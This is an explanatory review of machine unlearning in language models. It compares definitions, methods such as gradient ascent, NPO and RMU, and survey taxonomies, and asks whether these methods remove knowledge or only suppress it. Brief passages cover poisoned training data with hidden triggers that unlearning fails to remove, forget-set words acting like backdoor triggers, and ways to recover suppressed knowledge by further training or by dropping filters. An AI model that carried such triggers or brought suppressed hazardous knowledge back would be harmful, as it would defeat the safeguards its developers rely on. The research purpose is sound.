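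"Forget Stephen King" is ambiguous in a different way, because it could refer to the man or to something he wrote. Suppose the developer supplies ten pages of *The Shining* as a forget set. Those pages could be a sample of that novel, of King's prose, or of horror fiction in general. Each reading gives a different S_full and a different reference model, so Triantafillou and colleagues' definition can't be applied until someone chooses one. Under Yoon and colleagues' proposal, the developer could specify the complete text of the novels as the target to unlearn. The resulting model should still be able to describe the plots, using information from reviews and encyclopedia articles. That would be correct by the definition, but it might not satisfy a publisher who expected the model to retain nothing about the books.

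In the third case, the forget set is clear. A developer trains its model, without another company's permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by that company's model, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics. The company later demands that the developer make its model unlearn the solutions. The developer trains the model to refuse the questions in that dataset, and the model no longer reproduces any of the solutions. It still solves new problems as well as it did before the refusal training.

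Yoon and colleagues call this surviving skill a derived capability, meaning an ability that plausibly came from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. How much of the skill should be removed depends on what the model could do without the solutions. Suppose it solves 80% of a set of new problems, and a model retrained without the unauthorised data solves 55%. Successful unlearning should lower the score to about 55%. If the score stays at 80%, the model still benefits from the data, and if it falls to 10%, the developer has also removed mathematics that the model learned legitimately. If the retrained model also solved 80%, the skill should stay.

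In the slides for their conference talk, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) simplify the case by having the retrained model lose the ability. Their paper is rightly more careful, since most large models are trained on plenty of other mathematics. Removing any one solution would probably make no measurable difference either, so the memorisation scores of individual solutions could all be close to zero even if the whole set had a large effect.

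In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the company is asking for untraining. Unlearning would remove mathematical reasoning altogether, including what the model learned from textbooks, which nobody in the example wants. The broader goal is therefore not always stricter or better. But even untraining is unwelcome to a developer, because the improved skill was the reason for using the data. Yoon and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that a method that deliberately keeps a skill learned from the forget set may be useful but isn't unlearning.

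The mathematics case is hypothetical, but researchers have tested something similar with poisoned data. An attacker designs this data to cause bad behaviour in general, such as a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave unlearning methods a forget set made up entirely of the poisoned examples. Yoon and colleagues report that existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model. So even a complete and exact forget set doesn't guarantee that a practical method will remove what the model derived from it. Many benchmarks only check whether the model still answers questions about the forget set, so Yoon and colleagues want tests to include new problems that draw on the same skill and to compare the results with those of a retrained model.

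### The case against new terms

Both papers respond to people who would rather keep the current terminology. One objection is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that these labels could describe either the input to unlearning or its result. If a developer supplies three documents, the process might change nothing, remove only those documents' influence, or remove a whole concept, depending on the documents and the method. It is unclear which of these results "data unlearning" would cover.

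Another objection is that each paper can explain which problem it studies. Triantafillou and colleagues grant that coordinating terms across such a large field would take a lot of work, but they think shared terms would make results easier to compare and stop reviewers from asking for the wrong tests. Their example is membership inference, which tries to detect whether a particular text was in the training data. It is a reasonable test of untraining, but it could be falsely reassuring when the goal is to remove a dangerous behaviour, because the model may show no sign of having seen the sample documents while still knowing everything in them from other sources.

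Yoon and colleagues agree that reliably withholding information often counts as enough forgetting when the only risk is that users will see it, but not when the application requires removing the data's influence, as in the mathematics case. In response to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model, they say developers can use a substitute if they disclose it, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before training on the data. They argue that a goal's difficulty does not justify using its name for an easier one.

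A deeper objection is that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants. Without the deleted data, it might make up a plausible birthday for the woman, or give the right one because another page mentions it. Yoon and colleagues regard both as acceptable results of unlearning. If the woman wants the model never to give her birthday, whatever its source, she is asking for a rule about outputs. Their strict definition is consistent, but under it many people who ask a company to "forget" something would not get what they had in mind.

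The most practical objection is that "unlearning" is already widely used and works well enough as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data" or "behaviour". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided that each qualifier comes with a specific guarantee and reference model. It is probably the better option now that two groups have proposed incompatible meanings for the unqualified word. If both meanings caught on, readers would have to check which one a paper used before they could understand its title, and hundreds of older papers would use neither. Xu and colleagues in effect adopt the compromise in their September survey. They keep "unlearning" as a broad term and ask that each request specify its target, what the model must preserve and which parts of the system it covers. For the woman's birthday, a developer would have to say whether the target is one page or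 the date, and she would learn more from that answer than from either definition of the word.

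## How language model surveys classify unlearning methods

After deciding whether the target is one page or the date itself, a developer still has to choose a method. Qiu and colleagues reviewed more than 180 papers on language model unlearning, but most of the methods build on a few techniques. A developer can train the model to make the unwanted text less likely, disrupt the model's internal activity, subtract one set of parameters from another, or leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs.

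### Gradient ascent and the retain loss

Ordinary training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model finds the correct text unlikely. If p(y|x) is the probability that the model answers question x with the text y, the loss is −log p(y|x). Gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues applied to language models in 2022, raises the loss on the forget set instead. This is the same as minimising

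L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y|x)

For the woman's birthday, x could be a question about the date and y the correct answer. Each step makes that answer a little less likely. The formula doesn't specify what should replace it, so the lost probability could go to a wrong date, a refusal or nonsense.

The formula also has no lower limit. The logarithm falls as much when the probability drops from 60% to 6% as when it drops from 0.6% to 0.06%. The second drop would make hardly any difference to the woman, but the parameters that change along the way also support other knowledge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, the model's general performance soon fell to zero. Its resemblance to the retrained reference on the forget set improved briefly and then also got worse, because the model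 had started to produce gibberish. A developer can stop before the collapse, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found no pattern in when to do so.

The usual remedy is to add a retain loss:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. Developers mostly use one of two retain losses:

L_retain = average over the retain set of −log p(y|x)

L_retain = average over the retain set of KL(p_original ‖ p)

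The version with −log p(y|x) is the ordinary training loss, so the model keeps learning the retain set while it unlearns the forget set. The version with KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. Minimizing it pushes the model to keep its original predictions on the retain set, including the wrong ones.

A retain loss doesn't remove the conflict, since the forget and retain terms can pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues that rescales the two gradients to equal length before combining them, so that neither overwhelms the other. Yao and colleagues combined gradient ascent with random answers and a KL retain loss. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yao and colleagues found it harder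 to preserve normal performance than to unlearn.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a common way of training chatbots, in which the developer supplies pairs of answers and the model learns to favour the better one. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as the worse answer in a pair, but doesn't include a better one.

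Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

L_NPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Like gradient ascent, NPO pushes the model to make the forgotten answer less likely, but this loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA with each example multiplied by a weight:

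weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Suppose the original model gives the woman's correct birthday 60% of the time, and β = 1:

| Current probability of the date | r | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.6% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |

When the date's probability has fallen to 0.6%, its weight in NPO is about a fiftieth of its weight in gradient ascent. Examples that the model has stopped producing then have almost no effect on the updates, which mostly depend on those it still produces. The updates therefore push the shared parameters away from their original values much less strongly, and a retain loss has less to counteract.

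The ratio r applies to the whole answer. If an answer has ten words and each becomes only 20% less likely, r is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and the weight falls to 0.19. A long answer can therefore lose most of its weight while every word is still fairly likely. A later variant, SimNPO, adjusts for length. The weight also depends on β. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 at r = 0.01, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

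Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the collapse that gradient ascent causes but doesn't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple two-category classifier, that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Taking a hundred times as many steps would multiply the distance by about a hundred under gradient ascent but add only a roughly fixed amount under NPO. The proof assumes that the forgotten examples have little in common, and it doesn't extend to language models.

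For language models, the evidence is experimental. Zhang and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, researchers can build the retrained reference with little compute by leaving some of them out of the fine-tuning. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model with the reference. A p-value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting, although it only shows that the test found no clear difference. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed and kept most of the model's general ability.

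The retain loss also helped with forgetting. As Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, the unlearned model resembled the reference more closely, but raising the weight further reduced the resemblance. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The model did give fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much as a model that had never read about them might. Models trained to say "I don't know" also tended to say it when asked common-sense questions.

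### Representation misdirection

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes NPO, which works on a model's outputs, from representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on its hidden representations. These representations, also called activations, are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Surveys credit RMU to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a paper about hazardous knowledge.

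Let h(t) be the updated model's activation for a word t at one chosen layer, and h_original(t) the original model's activation for the same word. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u, which then stays fixed, and a number c for how far to push:

L_forget = average over words in the forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over words in the retain set of ‖h(t) − h_original(t)‖²

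The double bars denote the distance between two activations. The forget loss pushes the model to represent every word of hazardous text as the same meaningless pattern, while the retain loss pushes it to represent harmless text as it did before. The developer minimises the forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, and usually updates only the chosen layer and the two before it to save memory.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that this steering makes the model less confident about its next word, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU worked less well in the middle and later layers. Their version, Adaptive RMU, scales the steering to the size of the original activation and works in most layers. Nonsensical answers are safe enough if the only aim is to withhold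 weapon instructions, but a model retrained without the hazardous papers would probably still write fluent sentences on the subject, some of them mistaken.

Unlearning can impair answers to harmless questions. One version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes CUT, a close relative of RMU that steers activations from those for "You are an expert" towards those for "You are a novice" instead of in a random direction. CUT lowered one model's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, and its score on a broad test of knowledge by only 1.5 points. But scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which gave the method little indication of how to tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language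 Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that models treated with RMU or its variants can also misbehave when a harmless question contains a single word from the forget set, and compares such words to backdoor triggers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the damage to a random push applied without regard to which features of an activation carry the unwanted knowledge, and proposes a more selective one.

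### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, begins by making the problem worse. To make a model less toxic, the developer fine-tunes a copy of it on toxic text and records how each parameter changed. The list of changes is a task vector, τ, and the developer subtracts it from the original parameters θ:

τ = θ_tuned − θ

θ_new = θ − τ

If fine-tuning moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53, the new model uses 0.47. The method assumes that if fine-tuning a copy of the model strengthens a behaviour, applying the opposite change to the original will weaken it. Si and colleagues compare subtracting small add-on modules, a form of the technique that needs less computation, to gradient ascent, because both reverse the direction of training.

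The copy also learns useful things, such as ordinary grammar and vocabulary, so the subtraction affects those too. A method called Ethos tries to separate the general part of the task vector from the undesirable part and subtracts only the undesirable part. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider task arithmetic unsuitable for removing single facts or particular passages, so it would be a poor choice for removing someone's birthday.

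### Input and output filters

A developer can add a hidden instruction not to discuss the woman and use a separate classifier to apply it only when a question is about her. An output filter can check each answer for her birthday before the user sees it. Thaker and colleagues found that simple guardrails like these were effective and took little computation, though Qiu and colleagues warn that they may be vulnerable to attacks. A method called ECO detects questions about her and corrupts the numbers that represent their words, so the model never receives the questions intact.

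Other methods adjust the model's word probabilities as it writes. In ULD, by Ji and colleagues, the developer trains a small assistant model to reproduce the forget set and little else. At each step, the assistant's score for each possible next word is subtracted from the main model's score. This makes words that the assistant strongly favours, such as a date from the forget set, less likely.

None of these methods deletes anything from the main model. Si and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 for methods that rely on examples in the prompt. The limitation matters most when a company releases a model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

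### Five ways to sort the same methods

The survey by Li, Geng and colleagues in the table below is listed under Geng's name in the list of main reviews. An asterisk means that the survey doesn't classify the method itself, but the placement follows from the survey's categories. For example, Si and colleagues wrote their survey before NPO or RMU existed.

| Survey | Main categories | NPO | RMU | Task arithmetic |
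|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues (2023) | Parameter optimisation; parameter merging; in-context learning | Parameter optimisation* | Parameter optimisation* | Parameter merging |
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2024) | Global weights; local weights; architecture; input and output | Global weights* | Local weights* | Local weights |
| Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) | Direct fine-tuning; localised parameter modification; auxiliary models; input and output | Direct fine-tuning | Localised parameter modification | Auxiliary models |
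| Qiu and colleagues (2025) | Training; post-training; inference | Post-training: text-based fine-tuning | Post-training: activation-based fine-tuning, and parameter localisation | Post-training: composite |
| *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) | Data; parameters; architecture; hybrid; other | Data | Parameters* | Parameters |

These schemes are most useful to someone who wants to know which methods they can use. A company that uses another firm's model over the internet can't change its parameters, so it can go directly to Si and colleagues' in-context methods or to the later surveys' input and output categories. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also separate methods that change existing weights from those that add new layers, which helps a developer who wants to keep the original model intact. Li, Geng and colleagues have a category for methods that use auxiliary models, which the developer has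 to train as well.

Qiu and colleagues group methods by the stage at which a developer can apply them. Their training stage consists mainly of versions of SISA, the exact method that retrains only part of a system. Researchers have adapted it to language models with less computation by freezing a general model and training only small added modules on separate portions of new data. This guarantees unlearning for data used in that later training, but not for data the general model was already trained on. Most methods therefore fall in the post-training stage, which Qiu and colleagues divide by how a method changes the parameters and, separately, by which parameters it changes. RMU appears in both groupings, for its loss and for its choice of layers.

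That separation avoids a problem in the other schemes, where a label may describe only one configuration of a method. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* treats RMU's target layer and the layers it updates as independent settings. A developer could set RMU to update nearly the whole model, which would make it global by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' definition even though its loss had not changed. Applying NPO to only a few layers would likewise make it local. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' placement of task arithmetic is doubtful even for the usual configuration, because subtracting a task vector can change every parameter, which meets their definition of a global method.

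The January 2026 survey, by Lizzo and Heck, has the least consistent boundaries between categories. They call gradient ascent and NPO data-centric because both change the training signal, but both work by changing parameters. They also include replacement text in the data category, yet put Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, which trains on replacement text, under parameters. They mention prompt-based methods first as hybrids and later under "other". They omit RMU, a method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, and cite *The WMDP Benchmark* only for its test questions. Their scheme is still useful for separating methods that mainly need suitable text from those that need a way to find and subtract part of a model.

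The surveys also disagree about how to classify ULD. Li, Geng and colleagues list it under auxiliary models, Qiu and colleagues under inference, and Lizzo and Heck under architecture. Each label is defensible, since ULD uses a second model, acts while the main model is answering and changes the system around it. The main model's parameters still contain everything they did before, which is not clear from any of the labels.

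### What the categories leave out

Two methods in the same category can have very different results. All five schemes group gradient ascent with NPO, and the two methods have closely related formulas, but on TOFU gradient ascent ruined the model, while NPO with a retain loss came close to the retrained reference. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' global category is even more mixed, because it contains both SISA, which is exact, and gradient ascent, which has no guarantee. They write that global methods offer a stronger guarantee than the others, which is true of SISA but not of gradient ascent.

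Methods in different categories can also produce similar results. A model with a filter that blocks questions about anthrax and an RMU model that answers them with nonsense may be equally useless to an attacker who can only type questions, though most of the schemes place the two methods far apart.

Li, Geng and colleagues try to connect technique with outcome by rating ten types of method as low, medium or high on preserving utility, robust forgetting and efficiency. Gradient ascent gets "high" for robust forgetting and "low" for utility, while preference optimisation, which includes NPO, gets "medium" for robust forgetting and "high" for utility. The ratings are quick to use, but the team ran no experiments of its own, and each preference optimisation grade covers both NPO and methods that train a model to say "I don't know". The ratings could also suggest that gradient ascent is the better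 choice when forgetting matters most, because they cover robustness but not resemblance to a retrained reference model, on which Zhang and colleagues found that NPO came closer.

Lizzo and Heck include a comparison on TOFU, in which their own method, UNLEARN, does best. They report that NPO forgets successfully but that the model loses much of its utility as the forget set grows. Zhang and colleagues found that the retain loss mattered more for larger forget sets, so results reported for NPO can depend heavily on the retain loss used with it. Lizzo and Heck also misdescribe TOFU's test. They say it compares the unlearned model with the original and that a high p-value indicates strong forgetting, but under that comparison a model that had forgotten nothing would get a perfect score.

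Qiu and colleagues argue that sorting methods by stage is clearer and more practical than sorting them by objective or intention. It probably is for a developer with a particular model and budget, but a regulator can't use it to tell whether the data is gone. Ren and colleagues sort by intention, classifying NPO and task arithmetic as attempts at removal and RMU as suppression. RMU's developers might disagree, since the Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark* describes the closely related CUT as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

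## Removal and suppression as two different goals

Whether RMU removes hazardous knowledge or only hides it depends on what removal means. Ren and colleagues define two goals in their June 2025 paper. A removal-intended method is meant to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set, or the trace left by training on it. A suppression-intended method restricts what the model outputs, though the model may still encode the data. Removing the woman's birthday would leave nothing in the parameters from which anyone could recover it, while suppressing it would only stop the model from giving the date.

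Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent, its variants such as NPO, and task arithmetic as removal. They classify everything else as suppression, including refusal training, training on wrong answers, RMU, hidden instructions and filters. They reason that a model stores what it learned in its parameters, so removal has to change them, whereas suppression can act anywhere between the question and the answer.

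Cooper and colleagues had separated the same two goals in December 2024 but defined them differently. They define removal as retraining without the data or using a method proven to give a similar result. By this definition, most unlearning for generative AI is suppression, and gradient ascent would be too, since it has no such proof. They also point out that achieving one goal doesn't achieve the other. Just as a retrained model might still draw Spiderman, a model retrained without a person's records might, if a user supplies an address and other details, infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

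Ren and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression only in their verbal definitions, not in their formula for unlearning. The formula minimizes the difference between the output probabilities of the unlearned model and those of the retrained reference. In principle, an unchanged model behind a perfect filter could bring that difference to zero.

### The argument that removal methods only suppress

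Ren and colleagues define a class of removal methods but argue that gradient ascent and its variants don't belong in it, partly because of the form of the loss. Gradient ascent lowers p(y|x), the probability of the answer y after the question x, which they interpret as an instruction to make the output worse if x is in the prompt. The formula doesn't refer to where the model stores the fact, so training can satisfy it by changing how the model responds to the question, without removing the fact.

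That reading is right, but it proves less than they suggest, because a loss defined on certain prompts can change a model well beyond them. Ordinary training has the same form. It raises p(y|x) for particular passages, and models still learn facts from those passages that they can use to answer quite different questions.

Chang and Lee found that models keep more of their utility after unlearning when the retain set shares the forget set's sentence patterns. Gradient ascent on the sentence "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988" makes "was born in" less likely as well as "1988", and retain sentences with the same structure repair some of the damage. This shows that the loss is imprecise, but not whether it removes the date or only suppresses it, since it would be equally imprecise in either case.

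Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined how unlearning changes a model's internal representations in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*. They divided TOFU's questions about invented authors into three groups. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral on two of the groups, then used either NPO or gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set) to make the models forget one of those two. They reduced the models' representations of all three groups to two dimensions and plotted them. Before unlearning, the groups looked alike. Afterwards, the forgotten group was far from both the retained group and the group the models had never seen.

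A model with no trace of the forgotten data should treat it like the never-seen data, so the separation is good evidence that these models don't match the retrained reference. More separation also went with better forgetting, although this comparison covered only four combinations of model and method. But a model can recognise a question without knowing the answer, so the separate cluster could be a trace of the unlearning in a model that has lost the facts.

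Ren, Dai and colleagues next combined an ordinary question and a question about forgotten material in the same prompt, such as "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon*?" The representations of these mixed prompts moved towards the forgotten cluster, and the models answered the ordinary questions less accurately than before. They conclude that forgotten material has become an unlearning signal, and that when it appears in a prompt, the model behaves as if it were ignorant, even of things it should know.

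Thaker and colleagues ran a control that makes it less likely that this result arises simply because two questions at once are harder. They paired TOFU questions in the same way and gave one pair to a retrained model, which correctly named the retained author and gave a wrong answer about the forgotten one. A model that had unlearned by preference optimisation declined to answer either question. In a separate test, they replaced one wrong option in ordinary multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the hazardous texts. An RMU model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 28%, while the original model generally did better after the change.

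However, plain gradient ascent passed their paired test. Its answers to the retained questions were about as good in a pair as alone, though worse than those of the other methods in both cases. Ren and colleagues present this paper as the origin of their explanation of gradient ascent but don't mention that result. The retain loss may explain the difference. Gradient difference rewards a model for answering badly on the forget set and well elsewhere, which is easy to do by learning to tell the two apart. Plain gradient ascent doesn't reward good answers elsewhere. If that is right, the retain loss, which is usually added to limit collateral damage, helps create the signal.

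*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) extends the comparison with backdoor triggers to preference optimisation as well as RMU. According to the paper, both kinds of method teach the model to link words from the forget set to a disrupted representation.

All this supports the existence of a signal, but to show suppression, Ren and colleagues also need evidence that the knowledge is still there. Some experiments brought forgotten knowledge back with new prompts or further training. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also identified "concept vectors", parts of the parameters that encode particular concepts, for hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while directly ablating them removed the associated knowledge. This is better evidence of suppression than the clusters,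 because it concerns the stored knowledge as well as the response to a prompt.

If unlearning amounts to recognising a topic and suppressing the answer, a developer can build the two parts explicitly. Ren, Dai and colleagues do this with a small module that changes an activation h as follows:

h_new = h + g(h) · φ(h)

Here φ is a learned correction that steers the model away from the forgotten answer, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate should be close to 1 for questions about the forget set and close to 0 for everything else. The module is less than 0.05% of the model's size, and it cut training time by more than 95%. The original parameters don't change, so the method suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it.

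### Unlearning in the wrong place

Some methods first try to find the parameters that store a fact and then change only those. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether successful forgetting with such a method shows that it found the fact and deleted it. They used three location methods to pick the 10% of vectors in the feed-forward layers most relevant to TOFU's forget set, applied NPO to those vectors, and repeated the process with a random 10%. The random choice gave a better balance of forgetting and retention in both models they tried, though for Llama 3.1 the margin over the best location method was tiny, 0.529 against 0.525 on their main score.

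The location methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones. They trained each model on the retain set, then on the forget set while allowing only a randomly chosen 10% of the vectors to change. Everything the model learned from the forget set therefore came from changes in that region. They then ran four unlearning methods on that region and separately on a random 10% that didn't overlap with it. Scores did not differ significantly between the two regions for either model, with every p-value above 0.3.

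In the second case, the vectors that had learned the forget set did not change. The model appeared to have forgotten because changes elsewhere counteracted them, and reversing those changes would restore the original model. Good scores after an edit therefore don't show that the edit changed the stored fact. Ren and colleagues draw a milder conclusion, that no fixed set of parameters is necessary for unlearning. That holds for the outputs Lee and colleagues measured, but they didn't test whether the knowledge was harder to recover when the edit was made in the right place.

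In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with one billion and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and confined each group of people to its own 5% of the eligible parameters. They then scored unlearning methods by how well their changes picked out the parameters that held the forget set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored only 0.515, although it made the model forget almost as well as a simple method that was given the right parameters. The simple method scored 0.915, and email addresses were hardest to recover after it was used. Numerical details such as phone numbers were equally hard to recover after either method.

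So the location of an edit may affect whether the knowledge comes back, even if it has little effect on what the model says. Boglioni and colleagues also explain that developers can't easily check where an ordinary model stores a fact. Nobody knows the location independently, so comparing two location methods only shows whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoid this problem by using models in which the location is fixed in advance, but they acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be so neatly confined.

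### Can intention sort methods?

An algorithm has no intentions, and different developers can use the same one for different reasons. A company might use NPO to comply with a deletion request or just to stop embarrassing answers. Ren and colleagues' taxonomy therefore records what a method's inventors hoped for, or what its formula seems designed to do. Their own evidence suggests that most methods in the removal class only suppress knowledge, so the class is defined by a goal that most of its methods don't achieve.

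Some placements are also hard to explain by intention. Methods that locate and prune the responsible parameters are classed as suppression, although deleting the parameters that store something looks like an attempt to remove it. LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original parameters and trains small additions, counts as suppression whatever loss the developer uses. Running gradient ascent through LoRA therefore combines a loss intended for removal with a method classed as suppression.

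Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, draw the line by uncertainty instead, and reverse two of Ren and colleagues' placements. They call a fact unlearned if the model is as uncertain about it as a model trained without it:

H(answer | question; D) ≈ H(answer | question; D without the fact)

D is the training data and H is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With three options, H is about 1.10 if they are equally likely and about 0.39 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. Obfuscation adds false associations but leaves the true one in place. One example from the paper is the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. An obfuscated model might say "Berlin" when asked where he was born, yet choose Rantzau from a list.

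By this test, Sun and colleagues class NPO as obfuscation and treat "I don't know" as a sign of real unlearning, while Ren and colleagues class NPO as intended removal and refusal training as suppression. Sun and colleagues' own method trains a model to give every option in multiple-choice questions about a person the same probability, and the trained model declined to answer about 93% of open questions. But because the training uses questions about that person, Ren and colleagues' argument from the loss applies to this method too. Equal probabilities also may not match those of the retrained reference model, because a model that had never read about Wattenbach might still guess a German town from his name.

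A method's intended goal is still useful for deciding how to test it. If a company says its method removes data, it should have to show that nobody can recover the data. If it claims only to block certain answers, testing the model's answers may be enough. Ren and colleagues want their taxonomy to help match methods to what regulators and users expect, and it can do that as long as nobody takes the label "removal-intended" as evidence that a method has removed the data.

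### Definitions based on operations

Xu and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey, define terms mostly by what an operator does and keep the evidence separate:

| Term | What the operator does | For the woman's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | Removes a source record | Deletes her page from the training files |
| State deletion | Removes an item from a prompt, index, cache or memory | Deletes the date from a chatbot's saved notes |
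| Behavioural suppression | Blocks an output, while the influence may remain recoverable | Filters the date out of answers |
| Knowledge editing | Replaces an association | Trains the model to give another date |
| Parametric unlearning | Changes parameters to try to remove the target | Runs NPO on questions about the date |
| System-level unlearning | Coordinates changes across all the relevant components and checks that they last | Does whatever the request requires, then tests again after later updates |

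Only system-level unlearning includes a check in its definition. For parametric unlearning, Xu and colleagues say that changing parameters doesn't establish success. Gradient ascent can therefore still count as parametric unlearning if it turns out to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, whereas the same finding would undermine its place in Ren and colleagues' scheme. Parametric unlearning is defined by an aim and behavioural suppression partly by a result, so the categories overlap, and a single run of gradient ascent could be both.

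A claim of removal has to pass a separate test with three conditions:

V ≤ ε, Q ≥ η, D ≤ κ

V is the target's remaining influence, Q is the model's utility, and D is the amount of unrelated change. The evaluator sets the limits ε, η and κ in advance. The conditions must hold for every route by which the information could return, every type of access tested and every time the evaluator checks. If even one route, such as a chatbot's memory, hasn't been tested, the claim is unsupported. Passing doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, because the test covers only the attacks and routes on the evaluator's list.

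### Removal without a retrained reference

Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model, so a definition of removal that didn't refer to a retrained model would be very useful. Sun and colleagues' definition does refer to one, because it compares the model's uncertainty with that of a model trained without the fact. Triantafillou and colleagues also need a reference, and theirs may require a list of every example of a behaviour. Xu and colleagues accept that some requests don't identify any training data, but they still ask for an explicit target and some reference for the evaluation.

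Concept vectors offer a way round this. An auditor could locate the vectors for a concept in the original model and check whether unlearning changed them, without training anything from scratch. The audit would be only as good as the method used to locate the vectors, though. Ablating the vectors removes the knowledge, which shows that they contribute to it, but the knowledge might also be stored somewhere the method missed.

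A fact could also be counted as removed if no attack can recover it, but a successful attack doesn't always mean that the fact was in the model. Ren and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on attacks that adjust the numbers representing the words of a prompt. These attacks can make a model produce text it has never seen, in which case the information comes from the attack. So an auditor has to know how easily the same attack would work on a model that never had the fact. That model could be smaller, or an earlier version of the model being tested, but it serves the same purpose as the retrained reference. Developers can look for evidence of removal without retraining, but what counts as removal still depends on how a model without the data would behave.

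### When suppression is enough

Many companies let people use a model over the internet without giving them its parameters. In these cases, Ren and colleagues think suppression may be sufficient, provided that the model no longer reproduces the target under expected conditions of use. They would allow developers to prefer suppression to removal where it meets the practical requirements. They still want research on removal to continue, partly because it could reveal how models store knowledge.

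Suppression is hard to achieve even against plain questions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) considers a user who can't see the parameters and uses no special attack, only plain questions in various formats. Unlearning methods still did not reliably keep the forgotten knowledge from coming out. A company that relies on suppression therefore has to test many ways of asking for the same thing, and a filter around the model may work better than a change to the model itself.

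Suppression also can't satisfy every request, however well it works. It wouldn't remove the mathematical skill a developer gained from another company's solutions, and it might not meet a law that requires deletion. Cooper and colleagues add that a filter has to recognise what it blocks. A filter that catches the woman's birthday needs the date or an equivalent, so the company would have to keep the information she asked it to delete. Some of the systems in Ren and colleagues' suppression class go further and store the whole forget set in a searchable database to detect questions about it.

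An interface helps because the company controls everything between the user and the model. It can check questions and answers, limit the number of attempts, close accounts and fix reported weaknesses. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model through the interface, it gives up part of that control, since further training is one way to bring back suppressed knowledge.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up nearly all control over it. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without its filters, examine its activations and train it on whatever they like. If the developer supplied the unlearning as a separate module, like the one that Ren, Dai and colleagues designed, the user can leave the module out. Tests of the model's answers are then a poor measure of the risk, because the user decides how to run it. If someone finds a way to recover unlearned information, such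 as a person's birthday, a year after release, the developer can fix its own copy of the model but not the copies that other people have already downloaded.

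## Experiments that bring forgotten knowledge back

Researchers check whether an unlearned model still holds a fact, such as a woman's birthday, by trying to recover it. In a recovery test, they ask new kinds of questions, compress the model's parameters, interfere with its activations or train it a little further, then measure how much of the forgotten knowledge it can produce. Relearning occurs when a little further training brings forgotten knowledge back faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

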